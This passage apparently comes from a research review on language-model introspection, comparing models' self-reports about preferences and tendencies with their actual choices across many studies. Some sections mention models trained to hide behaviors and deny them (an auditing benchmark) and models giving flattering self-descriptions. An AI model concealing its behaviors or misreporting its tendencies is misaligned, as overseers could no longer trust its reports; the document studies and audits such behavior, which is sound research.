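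The correlation across models, which avoids the problem of units, was 0.36. Its margin of error ran from −0.04 to 0.66, so the data fit anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Among individual models, Grok 4 Fast scored 89 percent on self-report and 56 percent on choices, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and 85 percent.

Matching the questions more closely to the behavior did not clearly improve the results. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) started from 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded each one as a statement about the advice a model gives, then turned it into up to 16 requests for advice with two possible answers. Human reviewers checked that one answer supported the statement and the other opposed it. Twenty-five models rated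 their agreement with the statements and answered the requests.

The mismatch was clearest for impulsiveness. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint of the scale, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison used only requests on which people disagreed, so that models would not score as impulsive for giving the obviously right advice.

That selection makes the mismatch look worse than it is. Between 30 and 70 percent of people preferred the impulsive action on each of these requests, so a model that recommended it 55 percent of the time could be about as impulsive as a typical person. The models' self-ratings also often failed to predict how they ranked against each other in how impulsive or how empathetic their advice was, which is better evidence of a mismatch.

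All three questionnaire studies compare models with one another, which makes accurate self-report harder. To score well, a model must rate itself correctly relative to two dozen others, though it may have little information about how they behave. Models may also use the same scale differently, so that one gives a 6 to a tendency that another would give a 4. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model only with itself in other conditions, so differences in how models use the scale can't explain their low correlations.

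### Reasons for choosing a hotel

Models appear to describe their preferences much more accurately when they explain a choice they have just made. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, twelve models recommended one of five invented hotels and gave a reason in a sentence or two. Each model did this for 3,024 sets of hotels. The researchers varied the hotels' features at random to measure how much each feature changed the chance of a recommendation.

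| Feature | Largest effect on the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | +31.6 | 36% |
| Price | −30.0 | 34% |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | 13% |
| Number of reviews | +8.3 | 9% |
| Position in the list | −3.7 | 4% |
| Membership of a chain | −1.8 | 2% |
| Recent reviews | +1.6 | 2% |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 | 0% |

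A model could reach the rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 between mentions and influence with very little self-knowledge. If, in its stated reasons, it correctly ranked guest rating and price at the top, as most travelers would guess, and ranked the other six features at random, the expected rank correlation would be 0.58. If it also ranked eco-certification correctly in third place and the other five at random, the expected correlation would be 0.76.

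It also helped that each model wrote its reason right after its choice, with the hotel descriptions still in its context. A model that picked a hotel with a high rating and a low price could cite both without being able to report how much weight it generally gives each. In the random-weight experiments, the models gave their reports in a new conversation, where they had made no choices to explain.

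A hotel's position in the list influenced the models' recommendations, with Gemini 2.0 Flash favoring the first hotel by about 26 points, but the models mentioned position in at most 0.7 percent of their reasons. They also rarely mentioned the number of reviews. By contrast, one model cited the hotel's brand in 55 percent of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2 percent of the influence across the models. The models seem more likely to cite features that sound like good grounds for a choice, unlike position in a list.

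Comparing models would show whether their stated reasons reflect anything specific to each model. Eco-certification raised the chance of a recommendation by 0.2 percentage points in one model and by 29.9 in another. If models can report how they weigh features, the models that eco-certification affects strongly should mention it far more often than those it affects little. If the reasons come only from general knowledge about travelers, they should be similar in every model.

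### Why reports of trained preferences were more accurate

GPT-4o's reports of its random attribute weights correlated with its choices at 0.54, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.83. Both are far above the 0.04 for direct self-report of native tendencies, but much of the difference may come from what the researchers asked for.

A model can reach a correlation of 0.5 on attribute weights just by getting their signs right, but most rates of behavior have no sign. Models might therefore know little about strength in both cases, and the two sets of results might differ only because the correlation for attribute weights also reflects knowledge of direction.

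Weights may also be easier for a model to report than rates. The same weight on noise can affect every choice between hotels, whereas a model's rate of giving in depends on how it reacts to many different questions and objections. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model processing a prompt can represent how it will answer that prompt, but that no single run of the network contains its rate over many prompts. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

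The newer models in *Worth the Weight* reported their native preferences about homes as accurately as people did. Common sense may have helped them, but the result suggests that the type of question matters at least as much as where the preference came from.

Models also differ less from one another in their native behavior than in random preferences. When many models behave alike, a model's answers about itself can be fairly accurate and still be no more accurate than answers about AI agents in general.

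This explains the results for exam accuracy but not those for discrimination. About three quarters of the reliable variation in discrimination was specific to each model, and the exact items gave a correlation of +0.26 whether the question concerned the model or AI agents in general. On airline policy, almost all of the variation was model-specific, and models' predictions of their own behavior had a correlation of only +0.11 with what they did. The airline result is less certain because the evaluation had seven test conditions and the models saw only the start of each conversation.

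A third difference is pressure to look good. Companies train models to describe themselves as honest and safe, but have little reason to train them to deny that a fictional spy likes loud vacuum cleaners. The flattering shift in predicted rates shows that this pressure affects answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because direct self-report also did badly on exam accuracy (+0.06), where models had no misconduct to hide, and because asking about AI agents in general removed much of the pressure but raised the average correlation only to +0.16.

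Researchers could separate these explanations by asking models trained on random preference weights to predict rates. For example, they could ask a model in how many of 100 pairs it would pick the noisier hotel, then compare the answer with its choices. They could also have models trained on different weights predict one another's rates. If each model predicted only its own behavior well, the poor results for native tendencies would probably come from shared behavior or pressure to look good. If all the predictions were poor, the explanation would be that rates are hard for models to report.

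### When asking changes the answer

A report can also be inaccurate because asking about a state changes it. Martorell and Bianchi found this for ratings of affective states in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They held 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, and after every turn they asked it to rate, for example, how happy it was on a scale from 0 to 9. They left the question out of the continuing conversation.

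Martorell and Bianchi measured the state without asking the model about it by using their steering vector for that state as a probe, which measures how far the model's activations lie along the vector. They compared the probe's reading at the start of the model's answer to the rating question with its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply.

The rating question typically shifted the probe's reading by 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply caused a shift of the same size, so the shift had little to do with feelings. The ratings mostly followed the model's state after the question. Where ratings and probe readings were reliably linked, the probe explained 13.6 percent of the variation in ratings when read after the question, but only 2 percent when read over the reply before it.

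Some of that closer link may come from the measurement. After the question, the probe takes its reading at the same point where the model produces its rating, so it may partly pick up the number the model is about to give. The weak link with the earlier state is still a problem for anyone who uses such ratings to learn how a model was doing during a conversation.

Asking about preferences may disturb them less than asking about moods. A mood in these experiments is a pattern of activations that changes from turn to turn, whereas an attribute weight summarizes many choices, which researchers usually collect in separate conversations. Asking a model about its attribute weights doesn't change its parameters, so the question can't affect choices the model makes in other conversations. A model also reveals its preferences only when something prompts it to choose, so there is no undisturbed state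 for the question to disrupt.

Asking a model for five numerical weights may still activate different information than asking it to pick A or B, so the model could report the preferences active during the first request and act on others during the second. Asking for both in the same conversation would be a poor solution, because the model might adjust its choices to fit the weights it had just given.

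## Training models to report themselves more accurately

A model's reports may be inaccurate because the model lacks the information, or because it was never trained to put that information into words. Self-report training, or fine-tuning a model on correct reports about itself, helps distinguish these causes. If a few dozen examples improve the model's reports about preferences not covered by the examples, it probably had the information already. But training can also raise scores without adding self-knowledge, for example by teaching the model how to use the answer scale.

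### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second word of their reply to a given prompt. With this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on records of the first model's behavior and had both models predict how the first would behave. Models predicted their own behavior better than other models could, which they took as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that other models lack.

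There are two reasons for caution. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the advantage could come from differences between the models. A model's guess about what anyone would answer comes from the same network as its own answer, so the two may match without any self-examination. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that a model could also simulate itself by silently working out its answer and then reading off the second word. Simulation uses information that outsiders lack, but a single simulated answer shows what the model would do in one case, not how strong its general tendency is.

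Training also improved calibration, which bears on the strength of preferences. The probabilities a model assigned to its predictions came closer to the actual frequencies of its answers, even though the training examples contained only its most likely answer to each prompt. If a model picks a long-term investment in 70 percent of runs, for instance, a calibrated prediction puts about 70 percent on that choice. The models therefore had some information about how often they would give each answer that the examples didn't supply. However, this information appeared in the probabilities behind their predictions, not in a number they stated.

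The ability was also narrow. Models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, and *Looking Inward* reports failures on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in training.

### Training on 50 characters and testing on 50 others

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to report attribute weights, starting with versions that had already learned to choose for 100 characters. The new training set had one example per character. Each example used the same prompt as the earlier requests for reports, and the correct answer was the character's five target weights.

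They trained each model on the examples for 50 characters and tested its reports for the other 50, then swapped the two halves, repeated the process and averaged the results. Every character therefore counts toward the score, but the model is never scored on a character whose weights it has seen written out. Because the weights are random, the model can't use Macbeth's preferences about condos to infer Thor's preferences about refrigerators.

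| Preferences | Model | Report accuracy before | Report accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, for characters left out of the examples | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Trained, for characters left out of the examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Native, for new characters and products | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Native, for new characters and products | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

For the trained preferences, the average improvement has a margin of error from 0.16 to 0.29, so it is not noise. The reports went from explaining 29 percent of the variance in the learned weights to 55 percent for GPT-4o, and from 25 to 56 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

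Fifty examples contain only 250 numbers, none of them about the characters in the test, so the information behind the better reports must have come from the earlier training on choices. This fits the result from Atkinson and colleagues, whose largest Qwen3 model reached a report accuracy of 0.83 without any training on reports.

An accurate report should describe the learned weights, but Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights as correct answers so that the model couldn't learn to improve its reports by relying on common sense. For example, a model might have a target of −80 for condo size but learn only −50, because its original liking for large condos partly survived. If the correct answer in training were −50, the model could learn to shift every number toward ordinary taste. Its reports for new characters would then be more accurate, even though it had no better access to its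 own preferences. Training on the target weights can't teach this habit because they are random.

The drawback is that the training examples are slightly wrong, because they use the target weights instead of the weights the model learned. Even if the models reported their targets perfectly, their report accuracy would be only 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, the correlations between target and learned weights.

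### Direction, strength or use of the scale

The higher scores could still come from reporting direction alone. A report that gave only the sign of each weight would need about 93 percent of the signs right to score 0.74, or about 73 percent if all the mistakes fell on the weakest weights. For GPT-4o before self-report training, the corresponding figures were 81 and 57 percent. The rise from 81 to 93 percent would mean getting the direction right for about one more attribute in eight, which would explain the whole improvement.

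Measurement error makes it harder to explain the trained models' scores by knowledge of signs alone. If it were the only reason that learned weights differ from targets, a report with every sign right but no information about strength would score about 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The trained models scored 0.74 and 0.75, so without any knowledge of strength they would have needed to get practically every sign right. Incomplete training probably accounts for part of the difference between weights and targets, so they would have needed between 93 and 100 percent of signs right, if mistakes fall evenly. Some knowledge of strength therefore seems more likely after self-report training than before it. But this calculation assumes that the learned weights are as spread out as the targets. If they are closer to equal in size, signs alone could score higher.

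Learning to use the scale correctly could also explain much of the gain, because the models may have reported some negative weights as positive. A model that reported the exact size of every weight but left out the minus sign on half of its negative weights would have a report accuracy of only about 0.55. Since about half of the numbers in the training examples are negative, 50 examples could easily be enough to correct this error.

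The examples might also have taught the models to use the same range of numbers for every character. Using a narrow range for Macbeth and a wide one for Thor would lower the overall correlation.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the individual answers.

| What training improved | Share of correct signs | Correlation between absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of direction | Rises for positive and negative weights | Little change |
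| Use of the minus sign | Rises almost entirely for negative weights | Little change |
| A common scale for all characters | No change | Rises when pooled, but not within characters |
| Knowledge of strength | Little change | Rises both when pooled and within characters |

Researchers could compute both measures before and after training. They would need to average the within-character correlations over all 100 characters. Plunkett and colleagues have released their data and code, so this analysis may need no new experiments.

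Another test would be to repeat the training with the sizes in the examples shuffled but the signs unchanged. If report accuracy rose just as much, the information about strength in the original examples would not have helped.

### Preferences the researchers did not create

Self-report training would be much more useful if it also improved reports about native preferences. To test whether it does, Plunkett and colleagues used the 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to make up, such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* choosing between cereals.

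The team estimated the native weights from 100 choices per character. They compared the models' reports from before and after self-report training, which this time used examples for all 100 original characters. Report accuracy rose by 0.25 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini, at least as much as it had for the trained preferences.

Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to explain their behavior more generally. But the same result could have occurred if the models had only become better at expressing common sense, since common sense could guide both a model's choices for Valjean and its reports about them.

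The self-report examples contained random weights, so they can't have taught the models what people typically like, but they could have taught the models to express what they already knew. Many ordinary preferences are for less of something, such as a lower price or less noise. A model that learned to report negative weights for these attributes would describe typical preferences much better, and its reports would match its choices.

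For the trained preferences, the original models' reports showed how accurate common sense alone could be. The experiment on native preferences has no such control. The simplest control would be to compare GPT-4o's reports with GPT-4o-mini's choices, and vice versa. If each model's reports matched the other model's choices as closely as its own, the improvement would probably come from shared ideas about what people like.

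If each model's reports matched its own choices better than the other model's, that would be more encouraging but still not conclusive, for the reason given in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may have different ideas of Valjean's tastes. A model that used its own idea of Valjean both to choose and to report would match itself best without examining how it chooses.

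Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. They tested only choices between options with several attributes, so their results don't show whether the training would help a model report how often it lies or gives in to pushback.

### Training on measured rates of behavior

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether self-report training spreads from one kind of behavior to others. They fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior, using answers to yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, each covering one behavior. A yes indicated the behavior in some questions, and a no did in others.

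Suppose a model expresses a wish for more influence on 70 percent of the questions where answering yes expresses that wish, but on only 40 percent of those where answering no does. The 30-point gap reflects a tendency to say yes regardless of the content. Blandfort and Pawar chose to study this gap because it is barely correlated across models, so a model can't predict its own gap well from general knowledge about AI systems.

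In the main version of the training, each example showed a few questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer yes to. The correct answer was the model's measured rate, such as 83. Blandfort and Pawar then tested the models on 40 categories left out of training. The first three columns of numbers are correlations between predicted and measured gaps.

| Model | Original model and its own gap | Trained model and its current gap | Trained model and its gap before training | Change in the gap (0 to 1 scale) |
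|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict their own gap better, even in new categories. This is stronger evidence of graded self-prediction than the attribute weights, because the models gave rates on a fixed scale. But the prompts showed sample questions, so a model could have worked out its answers to those and estimated the rate from them.

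Training also changed the behavior the models were predicting. Blandfort and Pawar's own figures show that Qwen is a better example of a trained model describing its former behavior than Llama, their main example. Qwen's predictions were closer to its gap before training than to its gap after training. Llama's predictions were much closer to its gap after training, even though its behavior had changed the most.

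### Correct answers that go out of date

A model's reports can track its behavior as it changes, even if the training examples stay the same. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. The explanations it was trained to give were based on its behavior before training and stayed fixed. The model's behavior still changed somewhat, despite a penalty meant to discourage this.

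When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behavior 79 percent of the time for hints on exam questions, 82 percent for moral judgments of people in online stories, and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fit the old behavior better.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the training explanations can be partly wrong, as long as they stay similar enough to the model's current behavior. This makes it more plausible that training on target weights could teach a model to report its learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues could test this by checking whether the trained models' reports are closer to the learned weights than to the targets.

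The penalty might also solve the problem that Blandfort and Pawar describe, although Llama's predictions tracked a large change in behavior without a penalty. But Guo and colleagues scored explanations only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether a report would track a small change in the strength of a tendency.

### Limited transfer to other behaviors

The improvement in predicting yes-or-no answers mostly did not extend to direct self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar asked the trained models for such reports on up to four evaluations from their main benchmark. Averaged over the evaluations, the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose by at most 0.04 and stayed below 0.1 for every model trained on rates.

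Some individual changes were larger than the averages. Gemma's self-reports about discrimination improved by 0.41, while its self-reports about sycophancy went from −0.11 to −0.34. The improvement on discrimination was partly misleading, because training had made Gemma behave more like other models, so their average behavior also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12. Subtracting this from 0.41 leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The equivalent gains for the other three models were between 0.07 and 0.14.

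Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 examples. The models became much better at predicting properties of single answers, but hardly any better at reporting their general tendencies.

| Model | Correct predictions about single answers | Average correlation for direct self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
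| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

This fits their suggestion that, while processing a question, a model can represent its answer to one prompt but not its rate over many prompts. To test this directly, they propose giving a model a set of questions and asking it either to estimate its overall rate or to predict its answer to each question separately. The researchers would then average the separate predictions. If that average were more accurate than the overall estimate, the model would have the necessary information but fail to combine it.

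These results are consistent with those of Plunkett and colleagues. In both studies, models improved on new cases when the question stayed the same. Plunkett and colleagues moved from trained to native preferences but still asked for five weights on the same scale. Blandfort and Pawar changed both the behavior and the form of the question, which is a much harder test.

### Describing hidden behaviors

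Other methods train models to describe their learned behavior in words. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter that makes many different models do this. They first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks. They then attached the same adapter to these copies and trained it to make each one describe its own behavior. Finally, they trained the adapter further to favor accurate descriptions over false ones.

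The adapter can't store one correct answer, because the answer differs between copies. It has to use what each copy has learned, which also allows it to work on models it wasn't trained on.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were given extra training not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behavior in 59 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the next best method. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model.

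The adapter seems to bring out information that the models already have. In tests on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 69 percent of the performance of a much larger one. An adapter that small probably couldn't add a complex new ability. GPT-4o's gains from only 50 examples suggest the same conclusion.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models that lacked the behaviors covered in its training, it often made them describe those behaviors. A single report is therefore weak evidence that a model has the behavior, and researchers need to check it against what the model does.

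These reports give almost no information about how strong a behavior is. Another AI model judged whether each description matched the known behavior, but not whether it gave the right frequency. One group of training models had rare quirks, such as adding an invented time of day to their answers. The quirk appeared in 6 to 15 percent of each model's training examples, but the same description could count as correct whether the figure was 6 percent or 15 percent.

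Researchers could use such models to train the adapter to report how often a quirk appears, as a percentage, along with its description. They would first have to measure how often each finished model showed its quirk, because some never showed it in tests even though their training data contained it. The adapter's accuracy on new models would then show whether it could detect a quirk's strength as well as its presence.

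### Reporting whether a suggestion mattered

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report whether outside information had changed their answer. In the simplest case, a user asks a question and suggests an answer. The model replies, then adds a line naming the suggestion if the model relied on it, or "none" if it did not.

To find the correct report, the researchers asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had given the suggested answer, they classified the suggestion as follows:

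| Times the model gave the same answer without the suggestion | Correct report |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The suggestion mattered |
| 2 | None, because the researchers left out the case |
| 3 or 4 | The suggestion did not matter |

If the model had not given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as not having mattered. They then fine-tuned the model on its own responses, changing only the final line, and only where necessary.

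The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on suggestions that mattered and those that did not. A model that always gives the same report scores 0.50. With training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, it mentioned none of the suggestions that had mattered in this test. Afterward, it missed 14 percent of them and wrongly credited 14 percent of the suggestions that had not mattered.

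Zhou and colleagues also trained a copy of the model with the correct reports shuffled between examples. It scored 0.50, so learning the format alone did not improve its reports. Plunkett and colleagues had no equivalent control for their attribute weights.

A model can do well on this test without self-knowledge by reporting that the user's suggestion influenced it whenever its answer matches the suggestion. This rule is often correct because models rarely give a wrong answer that a user suggests unless the suggestion influenced them. Among answers that match the suggestion, where the rule is useless, the Qwen3 model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77. This smaller gain is better evidence that the model learned to distinguish influence from agreement.

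Transfer again depended on what the training covered. The main version used four kinds of outside information and also improved reports about some other kinds. Training only on users' suggestions lowered the balanced accuracy of reports about software tools' output from 0.72 to 0.53. Zhou and colleagues say their results show accurate reports of influence, not introspection.

The yes-or-no reports don't express how much a suggestion influenced the answer. A suggestion that raises the chance of an answer from 0 to 100 percent and one that raises it from 20 to 60 percent could both count as having mattered. With only four repeats, the classification is also unreliable for moderate influence. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time without the suggestion, the same suggestion has a 31 percent chance of counting as having mattered, a 31 percent chance of counting as not having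 mattered and a 38 percent chance of being excluded.

The same procedure could provide graded answers for training. Researchers could repeat each question 100 times with the suggestion and 100 times without it, then train the model to report the difference in percentage points. Each rate would have a standard error of at most 5 points, compared with up to 25 points with four repeats.

### Making reports depend on strength

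Even graded training examples might teach a model to rely on clues that accompany the right answer. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they trained models to report internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports depended on other signals correlated with the one the models were meant to report. They then altered that signal directly and trained the models to report the altered value. This made the reports more accurate, especially on data unlike the training data.

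A similar approach could make reports of preferences depend on their strength. Researchers could train many copies of a model to choose condos for Macbeth, each with a different negative weight on price and the same weights on everything else. They could then train one adapter to make each copy report its measured weight on price, and test the adapter on new copies with other negative weights. The direction of the preference and common sense about Macbeth would be the same for every copy, so any correlation between the reported and measured weights of the new copies would have to come from information about strength.

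## Inside models that report accurately

Measuring the accuracy of a model's reports can't show whether they draw on the information that guides its choices or on a separate description that training also stored. To find out, Atkinson and colleagues studied the LoRA adapters that hold what the model learned about the characters.

### Removing the adapter layer by layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 64 layers, and its adapter added parameters to all of them. Atkinson and colleagues compared the adapter at training steps 1,000 and 3,000. Both versions chose well, but their reports differed greatly in accuracy.

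They removed the adapter's layers in order, once starting from the first layer and once from the last, and measured choices and reports as they went. If an adapter stored the learned preferences entirely in layers 30 to 40, removing the first 25 layers would change little, while removing the first 45 would restore the model's original preferences. They summarized each series by the layer at which half of the total change had occurred.

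In the accurate version, these halfway points came 5 to 6 layers earlier. An accurate adapter for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model also stored its preferences early, so the pattern is not unique to Qwen3.

This fits the team's suggestion that a model can more easily put a preference into words if the preference is stored early. An experiment by Tang and colleagues makes the idea more plausible. They trained a small model to report the activation of one neuron at one word of a text, then replaced the activation with a random value and checked whether the report changed to match. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports tracked the new values fairly well for neurons in early layers near the end of the text, with correlations as high as 0.86, but did no better than chance for neurons in late layers at earlier words. Information about the activation has to pass through later layers to reach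 the place where the model writes its answer, and few layers remain after a late one.

The shift to earlier layers is only suggestive by itself. The step-3,000 version had trained three times as long and chose more accurately, so longer training might have separately caused the shift and the better reports.

### Training only some of the layers

A stronger test is to control where the model can store its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues did this with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers. They trained seven new versions with adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers.

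Choice performance reached 0.75 or more when the team trained at least 10 layers. Reports were much more accurate when the team trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when it also trained later layers.

An adapter on fewer layers also has fewer parameters, which might itself have improved accuracy. To check, the team froze the early layers and trained the rest. Report accuracy was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen. Adapters on the first 20 and the last 20 layers have the same number of parameters, but only the adapter on the first 20 produced accurate reports.

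The location of a preference affects how well this model can report it. The model's reports got worse when training could also change the late layers, even though this gave the model more room to learn. Perhaps changing the late layers is a quick way to get the right letter, so training changes the early ones less. Atkinson and colleagues don't explain why preferences move to earlier layers in longer training.

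The result fits either account of the reports. Early storage might let the model draw on the preference that guides its choices. It might also turn the training choices into ordinary knowledge about a character, which the model could repeat without drawing on anything else.

### Scoring the parts used for each task

If choices and reports draw on the same information, they should depend on the same parts of the adapter. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. Switching off each part in turn would measure these contributions directly but take an enormous number of runs.

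They applied the method to the 32 pairs of briefly trained models that chose equally well but differed greatly in report accuracy. In each pair, the brief training had added one small adapter to the step-1,000 version and another to the step-3,000 version.

1. Give the model a prompt and record the probabilities behind its answer with the small adapter fully on. For a choice, these are the probabilities at the single letter. For a report, they are the probabilities at each digit of the five numbers.
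2. Turn the adapter down to a fraction of its strength and measure how far the new probabilities are from the recorded ones.
3. Calculate how much this distance would change if each number the adapter adds to the network changed slightly, then multiply by the number itself. The result is that number's score.
4. Do this at seven strengths, from nearly off to nearly full, and average the scores.
5. Average again over 50 choice prompts, and separately over 50 report prompts. This gives two long lists of scores for the same parts of the adapter.
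6. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists: multiply the paired scores, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares.

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two tasks depend on the parts in the same proportions, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. Suppose an adapter had only three parts, with scores of 6, 3 and 0 for choosing. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 for reporting would give a similarity of 0.97, while scores of 0, 1 and 6 would give 0.07.

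This comparison doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it would work equally well if the model gave its weights in a code that the researchers couldn't read.

### Accurate and inaccurate adapters compared

| | Accurate reports | Inaccurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between choosing and reporting | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation of similarity | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Most important layer for choosing | 38 | 49 |
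| Most important layer for reporting | 38 | 38 |

The difference in average similarity is 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.16 to 0.36. In the inaccurate models, reports depend most on layer 38, as they do in the accurate models, but choices depend most on information that the adapter adds 11 layers later. This mismatch may explain why the reports are inaccurate.

The difference does not depend on how the team selected its pairs. When the team chose ten pairs at random instead, the difference was still 0.21. The number of strengths in step 4 matters more. With one to three strengths the difference was 0.10 or less, and with four to seven it was between 0.26 and 0.31.

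The two groups overlap considerably, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. If the similarities in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate model would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82 percent of the time, and about one accurate model in six would score below the average for inaccurate ones. A high score is therefore good evidence of accurate reports in this setting, but a low score is weak evidence either way.

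A more serious weakness is that every accurate adapter was attached to the step-3,000 version and every inaccurate one to the step-1,000 version, so the comparison among the 64 adapters is effectively between two underlying models. Anything else that changed between those steps could have raised the similarity, whether or not it affected the reports.

Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by looking within one model. They took the step-1,000 version without any small adapter and calculated similarity and report accuracy for each of its 100 characters. The correlation between the two was 0.197 (margin of error 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in report accuracy. Noise probably weakened this correlation, because each character's report accuracy comes from only five weights. Even so, the evidence that similarity is related to accuracy within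 a model is much weaker than the group averages suggest.

Attribution scores are also approximations. To check them, the team ranked each adapter's weight matrices by their scores on one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. They then measured how far the model's answer probabilities were from those it gave with the full adapter on. If that distance is 2.0 with the adapter off and 0.5 with ten matrices on, those ten have recovered 75 percent of the adapter's effect.

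Accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share. This is direct evidence that the parts that matter for choosing also affect reporting, and vice versa. But randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in the accurate adapters. Atkinson and colleagues take this as a further sign that the tasks share parts, but it could also mean that accurate adapters spread their effect more evenly, so that any small set of matrices recovers more.

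### Two explanations for an accurate number

Suppose fine-tuning has made a model choose loud vacuum systems for Jason Bourne, and the model gives noise a weight of 70 when asked. The model may have one internal representation of Bourne's taste that affects both the option it picks and the weight it reports. Or it may have learned two separate things from the same examples: to pick loud machines, and that Bourne likes loud machines.

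Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that their original experiment couldn't show whether the models were "looking inward" or whether fine-tuning had, as a side effect, disposed them to report the right weights.

Two members of that team, Morris and Plunkett (2025), later turned the problem into a general objection to experiments in which researchers change something inside a model and then ask the model about it. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* is their paper on this objection. Causal bypassing occurs when the change produces a correct report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report describes. Their example is a model that fine-tuning has made risk-seeking, and which has also stored the fact "I am risk-seeking". If its taste for risk disappeared but the stored fact remained, the model would still report being risk-seeking.

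Ruling this out requires a change that could plausibly produce a correct report only through the state itself. Morris and Plunkett knew of only one suitable experiment, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The vector makes the model more likely to say "bread", so naming the concept proves little. But a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so a correct "yes" is harder to explain by the vector's direct effect on the model's words.

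Even this case is open to dispute. One commenter on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggested that the vector might incline the model to mention bread, and that answering "yes" would let it do so. A follow-up used a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it noticed nothing, so it no longer had to answer "yes" to mention bread. The results were similar.

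Training on choices is a much less suitable change because fifty of Bourne's choices are evidence about what Bourne likes. A model that tends to learn facts about people from examples could therefore learn to describe Bourne's preferences correctly while also learning to make the new choices.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on internal states that can't be worked out from the prompt (privileged access), and it must come from a representation about another of the model's representations (second-order computation).

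Computer programs can illustrate second-order computation. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A simple rule could make a model report that someone had altered its activations whenever they became unusually large. The report might be right nearly every time and would depend on the model's real internal state, but the rule would only detect large activations and trigger a fixed sentence.

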